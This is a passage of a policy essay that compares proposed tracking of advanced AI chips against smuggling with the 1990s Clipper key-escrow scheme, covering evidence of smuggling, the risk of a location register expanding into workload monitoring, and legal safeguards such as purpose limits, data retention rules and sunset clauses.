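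Supporters of tracking argue that it could help American exports, because a government that knows where chips are has less reason to block sales to countries that smugglers use. O'Gara and colleagues make a similar argument, though they think confidence in the system might have to be extremely high before governments rolled back any controls.

Foreign buyers have not yet received much of that benefit. November's new licence requirements cover Malaysia and four other countries, and the main exemption is for buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter reports the transactions. The exemption does not depend on whether a buyer can prove where its chips are. A Malaysian company would have a reason to want tracking if it led to an easier licence.

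### Who pays and who gains

Clipper's customers paid for a feature that helped the police. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is free, and location checks should cost little per chip. The larger burdens are staff time, disputes over false alarms and lost customers. These fall mainly on cloud companies outside the United States, while the United States gets most of the security benefit.

Customers could avoid Clipper's drawbacks by not buying it, but Nvidia is making its software compulsory for many cloud companies in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

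Some other companies would gain. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of an NBC report, describes a letter to congressional leaders from GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis supporting a bill to prevent AI chip smuggling. The companies argue that better verification would increase chip sales and speed up export approvals, and acknowledge that they would benefit because they develop location technology. Trusted Information Systems had a similar interest in the 1990s, when it promoted its own key recovery design.

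Chip makers could gain from monitoring in a way their customers might dislike. O'Gara and colleagues note that some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, against the company's terms of service. This can be cheaper than buying data centre chips. Monitoring could help Nvidia stop this practice and charge different prices in the two markets. That gives a chip maker a reason to support monitoring, but a law meant to catch smugglers should not also help the company enforce its prices.

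Industry opposition has already weakened. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's new compliance programme is a shift from its earlier resistance to tighter controls. Nvidia now supports efforts in Congress to give the remote access rules a basis in law. The government had no equally important supporter in the software industry when it promoted key recovery.

### The evidence of need

In 1992, the FBI forecast that within three years no more than 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and that in the worst case all of them might become useless. Neither happened, and Abelson and colleagues judged that by 2015 police had much better surveillance capabilities than in 1992.

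The FBI's worry may have been reasonable even though its forecast failed, because the 1994 wiretap law may have prevented some of the losses the FBI expected. But the government justified escrow mainly by predicted harm, and the FBI, which made the forecast, wanted the new powers.

The evidence of chip smuggling is better because it concerns events that have already happened. A 2025 *Financial Times* investigation, which Transformer cites, found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's summary. The charges are unproven, but Nvidia's chief executive has since told senators that smuggling happens, which is against the company's interest to admit. Even the lower estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024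 would be a serious breach of the controls.

This evidence supports location checks much more than workload records, because a smuggled chip is in the wrong place whatever it is computing. A failed check also identifies particular chips, whereas an inspector who knows only a common smuggling route cannot tell which of many legal shipments to follow. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* underrates location tracking in arguing that it adds little because investigators already know that smugglers use Malaysia and Singapore.

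The need could also shrink if American policy changes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer in 2025 that location verification makes sense only while the government wants to restrict China's access to chips. The government now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case, though Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under those licences. If the government approves a sale, it no longer needs to stop anyone from smuggling the same chip. Congress, by contrast, is considering a ban on more advanced chips that would last at least 18 months.

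### From a location register to a record of computing

People feared in 1993 that voluntary escrow would lead to a ban on other encryption, and four years later a House committee approved one. With chip data, regulators could widen the purpose more gradually, by adding one field at a time to a location register:

| New field | Why a regulator might add it | What the register would then show |
|---|---|---|
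| Power use | To tell whether a silent chip is switched off or hidden | When each chip is busy |
| Customer and parent company | To enforce limits on remote access | Who rents the computing power |
| Links between data centres | To add up the computing power supplied across several sites | How an operator's sites work together |
| Type of work | To check a claim that the work is exempt | Whether the chips are training AI |
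| Number of operations | To verify a limit on training | The likely size of the next model |

Each addition has a sensible reason. Fleet Intelligence already combines signal delays with server telemetry, according to EconoTimes. The remote access rule gives regulators a reason to want the next three fields, because it restricts computing supplied to companies headquartered in China, even if the immediate customer is a subsidiary elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's threshold applies across data centres networked into a unified whole, and the rule also covers changes in use after export.

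The rule also exempts recommendation systems, which choose the products or posts that online shops and social media show to each user. A regulator could accept contracts as proof that a data centre is running such a system, but a suspicious inspector might also want readings from the chips. An export rule about who uses chips could therefore create a need to know what the chips are computing.

Malaysia is considering its own law to let the government monitor data centre operations, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). If the American and Malaysian governments both kept records, American law would not limit what Malaysia collected.

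Some widening of a mechanism's uses is deliberate and may be useful. O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to develop flexible hardware mechanisms so that governments and developers have options if AI becomes more dangerous. This is reasonable because designing new chips takes years. But a company that accepts a flexible mechanism for location checks cannot know what governments will later use it for. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance unless rules limit who gets the information and how they act on it.

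### Legal limits on widening

The most useful protection would be for the law to state its purpose narrowly. CPO Magazine reports that the original 2025 bill authorised further mechanisms to achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that the Commerce Secretary approved, which could cover almost any monitoring of AI. The basic requirement in the March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, is narrower and concerns whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". A final law should apply that limit to any stronger mechanisms that Commerce requires later.

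A purpose clause would work better with a list of permitted data. The law could allow the collection of only a chip's identity, its declared country, the signal delay and the result of the check. Commerce would have to ask Congress before collecting customers' names or power readings. The law could also forbid agencies and chip makers from using the data for other purposes, such as tax investigations or pricing.

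The bill's protection against kill switches is weaker than its supporters suggest. The CAIS Action Fund says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill prohibits them, but the clause it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality. Commerce could not use the bill to demand a kill switch, but a chip maker could still add one. The clause also offers little protection against workload monitoring, because software can record what a chip is doing without hindering it.

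Retention periods limit how much old data officials can use if the purpose of collection changes. Suppose the law requires companies to delete records of successful location checks after 30 days, and Congress allows a new use of the data in 2029. Officials could look back only a month. If companies had kept everything since 2027, officials could use two years of records that owners had supplied for a different reason. Investigators would need exceptions for failed checks and open cases, and a judge should approve any long extension.

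A sunset clause would end the programme on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it. Four years would give Commerce time to collect evidence, but renewal could become automatic if Congress put it in another large defence bill. The law should require Commerce to publish the number of chips checked, false alarms and confirmed diversions before each vote. The FBI's 1992 forecast included a number and a deadline, so people could later see that it was wrong. Supporters of chip tracking should make predictions that are as easy to check.

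When the law expires, companies and agencies should also delete the register, and any custodians should destroy their key shares. But they could not remove the signing keys built into the chips, so a later government could restart the checks quickly.

### What favours chip monitoring, and the critics' replies

Chip monitoring has several political advantages over Clipper. Only a few companies design and make the most advanced AI chips, so a regulator can negotiate with all of them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Rules for these chips need not affect ordinary computers or telephones. Critics can reply that having so few vendors also makes monitoring easier to expand. Nvidia did not need an act of Congress to require Fleet Intelligence, and one software update could change what thousands of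 customers report.

Most owners of data centre chips are companies, and a chip's location is much less private than a telephone conversation. But companies also rent their chips to others, such as a hospital analysing scans or a small firm developing a secret product. These customers have privacy interests even if they own no chips, because detailed workload records could expose what they are doing.

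The biggest commercial difference is probably that Clipper had to compete with free encryption programs that anyone could copy, while nobody can download an advanced AI chip. Buyers may still use older or Chinese chips, however, or rent computing power from someone else. Transformer reported in 2025 that China planned to triple its production of AI chips the following year. A smuggler who can fool the software that reports a chip's location also does not need a substitute for the chip.

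The government already licenses exports of advanced chips. Exporters have to say where the chips are going, and a location check tests whether that was true. Critics reply that a licence traditionally covered a particular sale, whereas tracking can continue for as long as someone uses the chip. The rules can also change several times in that time. The government issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, announced four months later that it would not enforce it, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

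Export controls also played a different part in the 1990s. The government then offered easier exports as a reward to companies that provided escrow, and the reward lost its value when the government relaxed the controls in 2000. Today the government wants to monitor chips to enforce the export controls themselves. Chip makers therefore cannot escape location checks by giving up a favourable licence, as software companies could escape escrow. But if the government relaxed controls on a particular chip, it would lose its main justification for tracking that chip. Officials who wanted to continue would have to give another reason, such as verifying limits on AI training, and ask Congress to approve it openly.
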